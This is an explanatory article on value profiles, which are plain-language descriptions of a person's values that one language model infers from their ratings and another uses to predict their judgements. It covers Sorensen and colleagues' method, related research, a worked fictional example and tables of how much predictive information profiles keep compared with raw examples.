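# Value profiles: describing a person's values in words, from examples of their judgements, to prompt a language model

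## What is a value profile, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A value profile is a short description, in ordinary language, of the values that could explain a person's past judgements. One language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue any text it is given) writes the description from a set of items and the person's judgements of them. A second language model uses the description to predict how the same person will judge something new. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method for uses including personalised AI systems and computational social science.

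### A disagreement in which nobody is mistaken

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has just failed his driving test for the third time, and the chatbot answers: "Third time? The bus drivers will be thrilled." Two people rate the reply. Ruth marks it toxic, because it mocks someone who has just admitted a failure. Owen marks it harmless, because a friend might say the same thing. Both of them read the exchange carefully and understood the question. (Ruth, Owen and the exchange are fictional.)

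Real raters often disagree like this. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected safety ratings of conversations in which people had deliberately tried to provoke a chatbot. In one part of the dataset, 104 raters in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations on 16 safety questions. If a rater saw a problem on any question, that rater's overall rating was "unsafe". Just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. The raters disagreed a good deal about individual conversations, which these totals alone don't show. A trust-and-safety expert also disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations, nearly always because the expert saw a danger that most of the crowd did not.

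Some differences between raters come from carelessness. Aroyo and colleagues had already dropped 19 of their original 123 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, and they acknowledge that separating sincere differences from rater error needs more research. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, distinguishes in principle between errors, such as attention slips, and variation, where two answers are both plausible. She avoids the word "disagreement" because it suggests that one side must be wrong.

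Machine learning developers usually ignore that line. They collect several ratings per item, take the majority vote, and train a model on the result as if it were the truth. Plank does not object to this for a question like "Does this image contain a bird?", but for "Is this comment toxic?" the procedure discards information. If 60 raters out of 100 call the bus joke harmless and 40 call it toxic, the dataset will record only "harmless", as it would after a unanimous vote. A model cannot learn from this label that people disagree about the joke, let alone that Ruth is among the 40.

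There are several ways to keep the disagreement that the vote discards. A model could learn to predict the split, such as 60 to 40, but this takes many ratings of the same item and doesn't show who disagrees or why. It could learn a typical answer for each demographic group, but this treats everyone in a group as alike. Sorensen and colleagues argue for modelling individuals. To the extent that people are consistent with themselves, each person gives one answer to each item, so ordinary training methods apply again. Raters don't need to have judged any of the same items, and adding up the individuals' predicted answers still gives the population's split.

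### Four things a model can know about Ruth

The goal of modelling individuals is to estimate *P(y | x, r)*, the probability that rater *r* gives the answer *y* to the item *x*. A language model's prompt therefore needs some representation of the rater. Sorensen and colleagues compare four, and the table gives an example of each for the fictional Ruth.

| What the model receives | Symbol | In Ruth's case |
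|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ∅ | Only the item: the reply about the driving test |
| Demographics | *D* | Woman, 52, white, lives in the United States, college degree |
| Examples | *Eₙ*, here with *n* = 4 | A reply full of swearing about a tax plan: not toxic. A dark joke about funerals: not toxic. A reply telling a user who failed an exam that he is obviously not very bright: toxic. A reply calling the people of some country lazy: toxic. |
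| Value profile | *V* | Tolerates swearing and dark humour. Objects to remarks that belittle a person or a group. Judges a remark by how it lands more than by what the speaker meant. Expects care towards people who have just admitted a weakness. |

Without information about the rater, the model can do no better than predict the average. It should give the bus joke a 40% chance of being rated "toxic", whether the rater is Ruth, Owen or anyone else. Demographics move the estimate towards the average for people who share Ruth's demographic traits, which helps to the extent that those people agree with one another. The four examples provide evidence about Ruth herself, but the model must infer the pattern in them, which is that she tolerates coarse language but objects to contempt. In a value profile, a person or a model has already put that pattern into words.

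Ruth's profile is made up, but it is written in the style of real ones. One profile that Sorensen and colleagues obtained from chatbot ratings contains the phrases "Narrow definition of toxicity" and "Focus on intent rather than impact", which would suit Owen fairly well. Another lists "Sensitivity to potential harm, even if unintentional".

A profile is a guess at values that could explain the ratings, and more than one guess may fit. Both replies that Ruth marked toxic make a sweeping claim without evidence, so a rater who cares mostly about accuracy might have given the same four answers. The bus joke belittles the man but asserts nothing, so a model should predict "toxic" if the profile reads "objects to remarks that belittle" and "not toxic" if it reads "objects to unfounded claims". Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that where several sets of values would support the same ratings,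 the choice among them may be arbitrary.

The rater is the person whose judgements are being predicted. The encoder is the model that reads the rater's examples and writes the profile. The decoder is the model that predicts the rater's answer to a new item, whether it works from a profile, from examples or from demographics. "Encoder" and "decoder" come from the autoencoder, a design in which one part of a system compresses its input and another part works from the compressed version. Here the compressed version is the profile, written in English.

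Held-out ratings are ratings that researchers keep from the encoder and use only for testing. Without them, an encoder could copy the rater's answers into the profile, and the decoder would seem to predict perfectly. If the bus joke is among Ruth's held-out items, her verdict on it tests whether the four lines in the table captured anything general about her.

There are also two ways to get a decoder to use its input. In few-shot prompting, a user puts examples in the prompt (the text a model gets before it answers), and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights, the internal numbers set by training. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on the task. Sorensen and colleagues only prompted their encoders, but they fine-tuned their decoders for all four representations. Their decoder with examples therefore combines a few-shot prompt with further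 training, so its scores may not hold for someone who only pastes a few ratings into a chatbot.

In the original experiments, decoders predicted held-out ratings better from raw examples than from profiles on all four large datasets, even though a profile states a pattern that the examples leave implicit. The idea that a summary can save something few-shot prompting loses is therefore a hypothesis that needs its own evidence. Whether or not it is true, profiles are easier for people to correct. Ruth could read four lines about herself and strike out the one that is wrong, which is much harder to do with a few dozen old ratings.

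### Where the idea came from

Taylor Sorensen, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, developed the method during an internship at Google DeepMind, with eight co-authors from the company. They released the paper as a preprint in March 2025 and published it that November at EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing. Sorensen's dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), presents the method as part of research on pluralistic alignment. Alignment research tries to make AI systems respect human values, and most of it has assumed that there is one set of values to respect; pluralistic alignment drops that assumption. An earlier project in the dissertation, Value Kaleidoscope, trained a model to judge a situation in light of a value stated in words, but somebody had to supply the value. The value profile method infers it from a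 person's previous judgements.

The idea of describing a person in readable text comes from research on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. These systems usually represent a user as a long list of numbers that the user can't interpret. In *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022) proposed replacing the numbers with a text short and clear enough for the user to check and edit. The system would first write a summary of limited length from the user's ratings, then make recommendations from that summary alone. The value profile method divides the work between its encoder and decoder in the same way.

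They also gave an illustrative film example, without an experiment. A viewer likes films including *The Shawshank Redemption* and *Star Trek* and dislikes *The Hangover*. The summary describes the viewer as liking prison films and science fiction and disliking romantic comedies. The viewer corrects it, explaining that they dislike drunken antics and would welcome a more refined romantic comedy. *Roman Holiday* then replaces *The Waterboy* in the suggestions. As with Ruth's two possible profiles, the first summary fitted the ratings but got the reason wrong, though here the user could see the error and fix it.

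Language models soon made the writing step practical. In *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) had a model compose profiles from users' reviews. Preferences that reviewers seldom mentioned never reached the profile, and the recommender had no access to anything the profile left out. Because the average rating was 4 out of 5, the vast majority of profiles listed only things the user liked. According to the background survey in *SteerEval* (2026), most studies report that recommenders with readable profiles are as accurate as existing systems, and sometimes more accurate, though the main purpose of these profiles is still to let users see and correct how the system represents them. These results are encouraging for readable text as a format, but they do not directly show whether a summary works better than the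 raw examples behind it, because the comparison is with conventional recommenders.

The other precursor infers principles from judgements. In constitutional AI, developers write a set of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses it to give the feedback on which another model trains. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this process. It starts from preference data, which are pairs of texts in which somebody has marked the better one, and looks for a list of at most *n* principles such that a language model, judging by that list alone, agrees with the original choices as often as possible. The procedure has a model propose principles for each pair, merges near-duplicates, tests each remaining principle on the data, and keeps those that help.

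In one test, Findeis and colleagues reversed all the labels in a dataset of human preferences, so that the worse text counted as the better one, and derived constitutions (short lists of principles) from 65 of the reversed pairs. On other pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 66% of the time with a constitution and 27% without one. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same constitutions, did no better than chance. So a short list of principles can carry information about what somebody prefers, provided the model can act on it. Findeis and colleagues named personal constitutions for individual users as one application, and tried the idea on users of a public chatbot-comparison site. Their principles are instructions, such as "select the more polite output", whereas a value profile describes a person, and the encoder is prompted for "general beliefs that could apply to other situations".

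### Two uses of the term

"Value profile" also has an older meaning, a set of scores from a psychological questionnaire. This meaning usually comes from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who treats values as stable priorities that guide a person across situations. The refined version of his theory has 19 values, arranged in a circle so that neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. They fall into four broad groups: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence. No value is good or bad in itself, and people differ in how they rank them.

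Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) use the term in this sense in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. They gave 959 people in the United States the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes a person, and the respondent rates how similar that person is to themselves on a scale from 1 to 6. They then averaged each respondent's answers for each value and compared each average with the respondent's overall level, which gave 19 numbers per person. A positive number means that the value matters more to the respondent than their values do on average.

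Scores like these can be turned into text, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh do in one of their comparisons, using labels that run from "Strongly prioritizes" to "Much lower priority". The two kinds of profile differ mainly in their source. The questionnaire records what people report about themselves in a fixed vocabulary, so any two respondents can be compared. An encoder works from the judgements people made, and may use whatever words fit. Ruth might score high on the values that concern other people's welfare, but a decoder could not infer from those scores whether she minds swearing. The inferred profile covers swearing because her ratings did, and for the same reason it may not help with a question about her career.

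The two kinds of profile also have different aims. Sorensen and colleagues score a profile by how well it predicts the rater's answers, whereas Poole and Jahanbakhsh want a chatbot's advice to reflect the user's priorities and explicitly do not try to predict choices. A result about one kind is thus weak evidence about the other. Below, "value profile" alone means free text inferred from a person's judgements, and "questionnaire profile" means the scores. This distinction reflects practice more than principle, since Sorensen and colleagues note that a rater's values might also come straight from a survey, and they inferred values from ratings because those were the data they had.

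## How is a profile extracted from labelled examples?

Sorensen and colleagues randomly split each rater's ratings into two parts. The encoder turns the first part into a bulleted list, which is the profile, and the researchers score the decoder's predictions on the second part.

The encoder makes only one attempt at a profile, and Sorensen and colleagues don't check whether the profile reproduces even the ratings it came from. Findeis and colleagues, by contrast, tested each principle before keeping it. Without such a test, a poor profile is noticed only later, when the predictions made from it are poor.

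### From seven ratings to one prediction

Suppose Ruth has rated seven chatbot replies. For a rater with *N* ratings, the size of the first part is a random whole number from 2 to *N* − 2, so each part has at least two ratings. Ruth's first part can therefore have from 2 to 5 ratings; say it has 5. Because the size varies, the decoder trains on profiles based on very few ratings as well as profiles based on many. Most real raters supply more ratings than Ruth does, and the averages for the four large datasets range from about 40 to 400 ratings per rater.

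The encoder therefore reads five of Ruth's judgements. Four are familiar: she accepted the swearing and the funeral joke, and marked the remarks about the failed exam and the lazy country toxic. In the fifth, she accepted a blunt list of the mistakes in a user's maths homework. From these the encoder might write:

- Tolerates swearing and dark humour
- Accepts blunt criticism of a person's work
- Objects to remarks that belittle a person or a group
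- May expect care towards people who have just admitted a weakness

The joke about the bus drivers is one of the two replies that the encoder did not see. The decoder receives this joke and the four lines above, but none of the five ratings. It returns a probability for each permitted answer, say 80% for "toxic" and 20% for "not toxic". (The profile and all of Ruth's probabilities are invented.)

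The score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder gave to the rater's real answer. For a rater with profile *v*, an item *x* and the real answer *y*, it is

loss = −ln *P*(*y* | *x*, *v*).

The loss uses natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat, and lower is better. Ruth marked the joke toxic, so the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22 nats. A decoder with no information about her would have given "toxic" its average probability of 40%, for a loss of 0.92. If a misleading profile had caused the decoder to give "toxic" only 20%, the loss would have been 1.61. Confident mistakes increase the loss sharply, so training pushes the decoder towards moderate probabilities where a profile has little bearing on the item.

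Sorensen and colleagues also split the raters at random, half into a training group and half into a test group, and repeat the experiment with five different splits. If Ruth is in the training group, they use her two remaining ratings to train the decoder to predict an answer from a profile and an item. If she is in the test group, they use those two ratings to test how well the decoder predicts the answers of someone whose ratings it was never trained on.

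The decoder may still have seen the test items in training. In OpinionQA, a set of American opinion surveys, some 10,000 people answered the same 77 questions, so the decoder has already trained on other people's answers to every test question. A good score there shows that a profile helps with a new person, but not how much it would help with a new question. In ValuePrism, a dataset of moral judgements, each of the 4,500 "raters" is a single value, right or duty, together with the verdicts it supports, rather than a person.

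### What the encoder prompt asks for

The prompt is four sentences followed by the rater's examples. It includes no sample profile and sets no limit on length. The effect of each instruction is visible in the profiles that Sorensen and colleagues print in their appendix.

The encoder must list values or beliefs that the rater *may* have, so real profiles are full of "may", "possible" and "potential". Some entries are unsurprising, such as "Discomfort with sexual topics" or "Acceptance of provocative or dark humor". Others describe the person's rating habits more than their values, such as "Possible misunderstanding of the task instructions" in one chatbot rater's profile. This entry could well improve predictions, since someone who has misread the instructions will probably keep misreading them, but it doesn't describe what the person cares about and would be no use on another task.

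The next instruction, "It is okay to be speculative as long as you are exhaustive," leads to long lists. For one ValuePrism rater, the encoder was given only two verdicts, that providing homes for the homeless is moral and that ending homelessness is moral, and it produced twelve entries. They include housing as a human right, the greatest good of the greatest number, religious charity, a favourable view of government intervention, and optimism about social change. Every rater in this dataset represents one value, right or duty, so at least some of the twelve must be surplus.

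Speculating may still be worthwhile, because the encoder doesn't have access to the items the decoder will be given, and the decoder can't recover anything the encoder left out. An unnecessary entry does less harm, because a trained decoder can learn to give little weight to entries that seldom matter.

Finally, the entries should be general enough to apply in other situations. Without this instruction, an encoder could just restate Ruth's ratings. "Dislikes hearing that the people of some country are lazy" would be accurate but useless for the joke about the bus drivers. The encoders followed the instruction unevenly. A profile of one British survey respondent includes "Disapproves of Theresa May's leadership", which is too specific. At the other extreme, the whole profile of one chatbot rater is "Respect for others". Almost anyone would agree with that, so it can't help a decoder tell one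 rater from another.

The format also has a drawback, because entries can conflict and a bulleted list doesn't rank them. Ruth tolerates humour but not belittling people, and the bus joke is humour that belittles somebody. Her profile doesn't specify which entry takes priority, so the decoder has to resolve the conflict. Sorensen and colleagues leave how decoders handle such conflicts to future work.

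A related experiment suggests that the missing ranking matters a good deal. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, took lists of principles that models had inferred from people's choices between two texts, and applied each list in two ways. In the first, a language model read the whole list and picked the better text. In the second, a model decided separately which text each principle favoured, and the text favoured by most principles won. The two methods picked the same text only 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Rewriting weak principles with the help of counterexamples raised agreement to 78%. These lists were instructions, not descriptions of people, but an unranked value profile also leaves the decoder to decide how much weight to give each value.

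### Why only the decoder was trained

Sorensen and colleagues fine-tune only the decoder and leave the encoder's weights unchanged, for three reasons. Prompted encoders already kept most of the predictive information in the examples, and an encoder that isn't fine-tuned still produces readable profiles and stays usable across datasets.

Profiles could become less readable if both models were trained together with a lower loss as the only goal, because training would favour any text that helped the decoder, whether or not it described the rater. For example, the encoder might come to write "Values tradition" for everyone who marks more than half of the replies toxic, while the decoder learned to interpret it that way. Predictions would be excellent, but Ruth's profile would contain a remark about tradition that had nothing to do with her, and deleting it would change the predictions in a way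 she couldn't foresee.

A frozen encoder can't contribute to such a code, because it receives no information about the decoder's successes and failures. It uses "tradition" in whatever sense it learned from ordinary text. The decoder can still learn odd associations, though. If the encoder happened to write "Inconsistency in application of criteria" mostly about lenient raters, the decoder could learn to treat that phrase as a sign of leniency. To check for this, Sorensen and colleagues asked another prompted model to match profiles with the decoder's predictions from them, and it did so far more often than chance. They used the pairs of profiles whose predictions differed most, so the check shows that large effects follow the plain meaning of the words, but smaller effects might not.

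A frozen encoder could work on all six datasets with the same prompt, whereas one trained on chatbot ratings might learn to write profiles only about toxicity.

Prompting alone worked well enough with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest of the three encoders that Sorensen and colleagues tried. But the other two were versions of Gemma 2, a smaller Google model, and their profiles did not improve predictions on the DICES chatbot ratings. Training might help such models. In *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (2026), for instance, profiles of online shoppers lost much of their generic wording and unsupported speculation as the model writing them was trained.

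The decoder needed training mainly to improve its probabilities. Untrained decoders could also use a profile, but their predictions were less accurate and their stated confidence was less reliable.

### Two profiles for the same five ratings

A handful of ratings rarely identifies a single set of values, which is the procedure's main weakness. Ruth's fifth rating does not remove the ambiguity in her first four. In the comparison below, profile A is the profile already given, which objects to belittling remarks, and profile B is an alternative that objects to unfounded claims.

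| Reply | Ruth's answer | Expected under profile A | Expected under profile B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing about a tax plan | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| Dark joke about funerals | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| Blunt list of mistakes in maths homework | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| User who failed an exam is "obviously not very bright" | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic |
| The people of some country are lazy | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic |
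| *Held out:* joke about the bus drivers | Toxic | Toxic | Not toxic |
| *Held out:* polite claim that the moon landings were staged | Not toxic | Not toxic | Toxic |

Both profiles fit everything the encoder was given, so it can choose between them only by estimating which kind of person is more common. With profile B, the decoder might give "toxic" a probability of only 15% for the bus joke, for a loss of 1.90 nats. That is about twice the loss of a decoder given no information about Ruth, so a plausible but mistaken profile can be worse than none.

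The instruction to be exhaustive offers some protection here. If the encoder listed both objections, the decoder might predict 55%, for a loss of 0.60, which is worse than profile A's loss but much better than profile B's. The long list about homelessness can be read the same way, as an encoder listing every explanation it can generate because two verdicts aren't enough to tell them apart. The resulting profile is vaguer, though, and would include a line or two that don't fit Ruth.

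The held-out ratings show which profile is better here only because they include items on which profiles A and B disagree. If both held-out items had been further slurs on foreigners, the two profiles would have scored equally well. A good score on held-out ratings is therefore evidence that a profile works for the sort of item the rater has been judging, but weaker evidence that it correctly describes the rater's reasons. A profile that gets the reasons wrong can fail when somebody uses it for something else.

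Clifford and colleagues found that different methods of inferring principles from the same choices could produce lists that reconstructed the choices equally well but differed substantially in meaning. Reconstruction accuracy averaged only about 65%, which left room for several imperfect explanations to perform equally well.

### People don't agree on the values in a text either

The results of a large annotation study suggest that asking people which values a rating expresses is unlikely to settle the matter. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had 1,079 Americans each rate 30 posts from the social network X, giving 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts. Participants first completed a short training and passed a test on the meanings of Schwartz's 19 values. They then scored how strongly each post expressed each value, on a scale from 0 to 6.

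They still disagreed a great deal. One post pointed out that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it saw concern for other people in it, and nobody saw tradition. But some thought it strongly expressed humility, as a reminder not to be too sure of what we think we know about others, while some saw hardly any.

To measure agreement, Epstein and colleagues compared how two people ranked the 19 values for the same post. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.20 between two people and 0.26 between one person and the average of everyone else who had rated the post. GPT-4o, used without special training, reached 0.17 with individual people, so it agreed with them less than they agreed with each other.

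These correlations make the disagreement look worse than it is. Suppose two people each see one faint value in an otherwise neutral post, but not the same one. They agree on 17 of the 19 values, yet their correlation is slightly below zero. If neither sees any values, they agree perfectly, but the calculation leaves that case out. Epstein and colleagues call the measure extremely conservative and advise using it only for comparisons. The distances between ratings are easier to interpret. On the 7-point scale, a person's rating differed from the average of the others by 1.1 points. The gap was widest for caring and humility, at 1.6, and narrowest for personal security, at 0.4.

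Some of the disagreement came from the annotators' own values. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, people who held the value were more likely to see it in a post. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people may project their own values onto what they read.

An encoder has a similar but harder task, because it must decide which values are at stake in an item and then which of them would explain the rater's verdict. The X study tested only the first part, with a fixed list of values, so it doesn't measure how often encoders go wrong. It does suggest that there is no agreed human answer to check a profile against, which is a good reason to judge profiles by their predictions, despite the limits of that test.

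Models also differ in how much evidence they need. *Value Faces* (2026) describes passages that offered only slight evidence about a value, such as somebody's decision to put off work, which might or might not show a low regard for conformity. GPT-5.2 and the smaller Gemma 3 27B each rated such passages consistently, but their ratings differed from each other. The paper treats this as a difference in standards rather than a clear error by either model. Its remedy was to have the model score the strength of the evidence for each value, and to give weakly supported values less weight. In pilot studies, this greatly improved agreement between the model's annotations and the users. The value profile prompt includes no such score, so an entry based on thirty ratings looks the same as an entry based on a single rating.

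### How many examples, and which ones?

Sorensen and colleagues leave the effect of the number and choice of ratings to future work. Because they split the ratings randomly, some profiles are written from two ratings and others from dozens or hundreds, and their main results average over all of them. Other studies provide indirect evidence about this effect.

Ruth's case suggests that the choice of examples matters. Ten more insults would give the encoder almost no new information, whereas her answer about the moon landings would distinguish profile A from profile B at once. Epstein and colleagues selected questions on this principle. In a preliminary study, 51 people rated the same 30 posts on all 19 values. The researchers then extracted the 25 main patterns of disagreement, which covered 86% of the variation between raters, and built a 25-item questionnaire from the combination of post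 and value that showed each pattern most clearly.

A statistical model that combined a person's answers to the selected questions with the predictions of a fine-tuned GPT-4o reached a correlation of 0.33 with that person's ratings, against 0.29 for the fine-tuned model alone. The improvement comes from having the answers, and it is unclear how much of it 25 random questions would have produced. The statistical model used the answers directly, without turning them into a profile. Sorensen and colleagues mention a similar possible application, a system that picks the items most likely to reveal a rater's values.

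The evidence is mixed on whether more examples help. *Taking a SEAT* (2025) used few-shot prompting to predict how individual annotators interpret the values in a text, and adding examples generally did not improve the predictions. According to the paper, this is probably because it chose the examples most similar to the text, so each added example was less relevant than the last. That explanation doesn't apply to an encoder, which writes one profile for all future items and so has no particular item to match.

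Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, give a reason to use many examples. They studied four annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each answer in writing. A simple classifier identified the annotator correctly 57% of the time from a single answer and explanation, compared with 25% by guessing, and 96% of the time from the average of 50. A single response mostly reflects the item, and the annotator's own tendencies become clearer over many responses. Chen and colleagues used 50 examples to write each annotator's value profile. The profiles also covered labelling tendencies and style of explanation, and the classifier surely picked up some of that style, so the number of examples needed to infer somebody's values could be quite different.

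The order of the examples may also affect the profile, since a language model can respond differently when the same material is reordered. Even with the order fixed, the encoder samples its text at random from likely continuations, so it could produce profile A in one run on Ruth's five ratings and profile B in another.

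## How much of the examples' predictive information does a profile keep?

A profile is much shorter than the ratings behind it, so some information about the rater is probably lost. Sorensen and colleagues measured how much by training some decoders on profiles and others on raw examples, then comparing their predictions. On three large datasets with human raters, the best profiles kept 71% to 76% of the information in the examples that the decoder could use. On a fourth, where each "rater" is a single value, they kept 94%. The percentages for human raters are probably somewhat too high, because the encoder often read more ratings than the decoder that worked from examples.

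### From prediction loss to usable information

A decoder's prediction loss is its average loss on all the held-out ratings. If giving the decoder a description of the rater lowers this average, the size of the drop is the usable information in the description.

In her two held-out ratings, Ruth called the bus joke toxic and the polite claim about the moon landings not toxic. In this example, which again uses invented probabilities, a decoder with no information about her gives those answers 40% and 75%, for losses of 0.92 and 0.29 and an average of 0.60. With her profile, it gives them 80% and 70%, for losses of 0.22 and 0.36 and an average of 0.29. The profile lowers the average loss by 0.31 nats, even though it makes the prediction about the moon landings slightly worse.

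The formal name for this quantity is conditional predictive V-information. The V stands for a family of predictors, here everything that the decoder could become through training, and has nothing to do with the *V* for a value profile. To keep the two apart, call the family *F*. For a description *R* of the rater, an item *X* and an answer *Y*, the definitions are

*H*(*Y* | *R*, *X*) = inf over *f* in *F* of E[−ln *f*(*y* | *r*, *x*)]

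*I*(*R* → *Y* | *X*) = *H*(*Y* | ∅, *X*) − *H*(*Y* | *R*, *X*)

Here *H* is the lowest average loss any predictor in the family could reach, and *I* is how much that loss falls when the predictor has the description.

A profile could in principle keep more than 100% of the examples' usable information, which is the information a particular decoder can use to predict Ruth's answers. This could happen if the encoder inferred something from Ruth's ratings that the decoder would have missed. Ordinary information theory puts no limit on the predictor's ability, so by that measure a profile can't contain more information about Ruth's answers than the examples it came from, and a profile in cipher would be as good as one in English.

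Nobody can search the whole family for the best predictor, so Sorensen and colleagues estimate *I* with two training runs. They fine-tune one copy of the decoder with the descriptions and another copy without them, on the same ratings, and subtract the two losses on raters that neither copy has seen. Information preserved is then a ratio of two such estimates:

information preserved = *I*(profiles → *Y* | *X*) / *I*(examples → *Y* | *X*)

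On OpinionQA, the set of American opinion surveys, the decoder's average loss was 0.987 nats without rater information, 0.870 with profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 0.829 with up to 32 of the rater's own answers.

- Usable information in the profiles: 0.987 − 0.870 = 0.117 nats
- Usable information in the examples: 0.987 − 0.829 = 0.158 nats
- Information preserved: 0.117 / 0.158 = 74%

If the average loss is *L* nats, e^(−*L*) is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the decoder gave to the real answers. On OpinionQA this was about 0.37 with no information about the rater, 0.42 with a profile and 0.44 with the examples. Accuracy, meaning how often the decoder's most probable answer was the right one, was 52.0% with no information, 60.3% with a profile and 62.3% with the examples.

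### The experiments

Sorensen and colleagues used six datasets. Four have more than 30,000 ratings each: OpinionQA, a hate-speech dataset with 864 raters, the larger part of the DICES chatbot ratings (990 conversations and 160 raters), and ValuePrism. The two smaller datasets are Habermas-Likert, with 3,100 seven-point ratings from a British opinion survey, and PRISM, with 8,000 choices between two chatbot replies. In every dataset, raters chose from a fixed list of answers.

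The decoder was always Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion weights. It was trained on the data only once, because longer training tends to harm a model's calibration. Three encoders wrote profiles for it: an instruction-following version of the same Gemma 2 9B, the larger Gemma 2 27B, and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The results are averages over the five random splits of the raters. The project took more than 650 training runs across all the variations.

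All of these models date from 2024 and are several generations old by late 2026. Sorensen and colleagues see no reason their results would be specific to the Gemma and Gemini families, but they tested no others. It's hard to guess how newer models would change the percentages. A better encoder should write more informative profiles, which would raise them, but a better decoder might also get more out of raw examples, which would lower them. It would be safer to look for a replication on current models before relying on the exact figures.

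### What the profiles kept

The table gives the results for the four large datasets, with profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro. "Examples" means the condition with the most examples, which was up to 16 on DICES and up to 32 on the others.

| Dataset | Loss, no rater information | Loss, profile | Loss, examples | Usable information, profile | Usable information, examples | Information preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
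| OpinionQA | 0.987 | 0.870 | 0.829 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 74% |
| Hate speech | 0.569 | 0.509 | 0.489 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 76% |
| DICES | 0.668 | 0.594 | 0.563 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 71% |
| ValuePrism | 0.852 | 0.566 | 0.547 | 0.286 | 0.305 | 94% |

(Losses and usable information are in nats. One difference is off by 0.001 because of rounding.)

Profiles improved predictions on all four datasets, but examples improved them more. On OpinionQA and the hate-speech data, the gap is many times the uncertainty in the measurements. It is narrower on DICES and ValuePrism, where the 95% confidence intervals for profiles and examples nearly touch. Accuracy follows the same order. On DICES, for instance, it was 71.8% without rater information, 75.7% with a profile and 77.0% with examples.

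I would not read much into ValuePrism's 94%, because each of its raters is a single value, which a short text about values can describe almost ideally. When the decoder received the true value instead of a profile, it did better than with either profiles or examples. People are harder to describe, so the relevant figures for human raters are the 71% to 76% on the other three datasets. The DICES figure is imprecise. It would range from 57% to 84% if the profile decoder's loss varied across its confidence interval and the other losses stayed the same.

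### How many examples is a profile worth?

Sorensen and colleagues also trained decoders on fewer examples, which gives a more concrete measure than a percentage. The next table shows the usable information, in nats, for each number of examples and, in the last column, for the Gemini profile.

| Dataset | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 0.023 | 0.050 | 0.081 | 0.117 | 0.143 | 0.158 | 0.117 |
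| Hate speech | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.047 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.079 | 0.060 |
| DICES | 0.025 | 0.044 | 0.066 | 0.089 | 0.105 | – | 0.074 |
| ValuePrism | 0.114 | 0.157 | 0.212 | 0.261 | 0.282 | 0.305 | 0.286 |

On OpinionQA, a profile carries almost exactly as much predictive information as eight examples. The equivalent number is between four and eight on the hate-speech data and DICES, and slightly more than 16 on ValuePrism.

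The encoder usually read far more than four ratings, so this doesn't mean that a profile written from four would be as useful as eight raw ones. Under the random split, it read about half of a rater's ratings on average, or roughly 20 on the hate-speech data and ValuePrism, more than 35 on OpinionQA, and about 200 on DICES. On DICES, where the ratings are judgements of conversations, a profile typically summarised about 200 ratings and was about as useful as five raw ones.

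If the only goal is good predictions and the decoder is like this one, the table suggests that a human rater's own ratings are the better choice when at least eight are available and fit in the prompt. This may not hold for a decoder without fine-tuning.

### A weaker encoder keeps much less

All the profiles so far came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest of the three encoders. The others did worse almost everywhere.

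| Encoder | OpinionQA | Hate speech | DICES | ValuePrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 18% | −14% | 72% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 76% | 33% | −36% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 76% | 71% | 94% |

Sorensen and colleagues conclude that larger encoders produce better profiles, which is broadly right but does not hold on every dataset. Gemma 2 27B did as well as Gemini on OpinionQA, and on DICES it did worse than the model a third of its size. Political opinions may be easy to summarise, since a phrase like "economically conservative" predicts many answers. Hate speech seems to need finer distinctions, and the gap between Gemma 2 27B and Gemini was larger there than on any other dataset except DICES.

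In the row for Gemma 2 9B, the encoder and decoder are versions of the same model, so this comparison is the closest to a test of whether a model gains or loses by summarising the ratings for itself. The profiles lost more than half of the usable information on all three datasets with human raters. With Gemini as the encoder, the profiles had the benefit of a more capable model's work, but the raw examples still gave the decoder more usable information.

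The estimated percentage can be negative, even though the true percentage can't be. A predictor can always ignore the profile, so the best predictor in the family never does worse with a profile than without one. But the estimate comes from one trained decoder per split, and training doesn't always find the best predictor. A decoder may learn to rely on phrases that happened to go with lenient ratings among the training raters, then apply them to new raters for whom those phrases don't predict leniency. This is more likely with DICES because it has only 160 raters, and the decoder trained on about 80 of them.

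Chance may also play a part. For Gemma 2 9B, the loss on DICES was 0.683 with profiles and 0.668 without, a difference well within the uncertainty. For Gemma 2 27B, the loss with profiles was 0.706, and the intervals barely meet, so those profiles probably did make the decoder's predictions worse. The −36% for Gemma 2 27B is the 0.038 nats of loss that its profiles added, divided by the 0.105 nats that examples removed.

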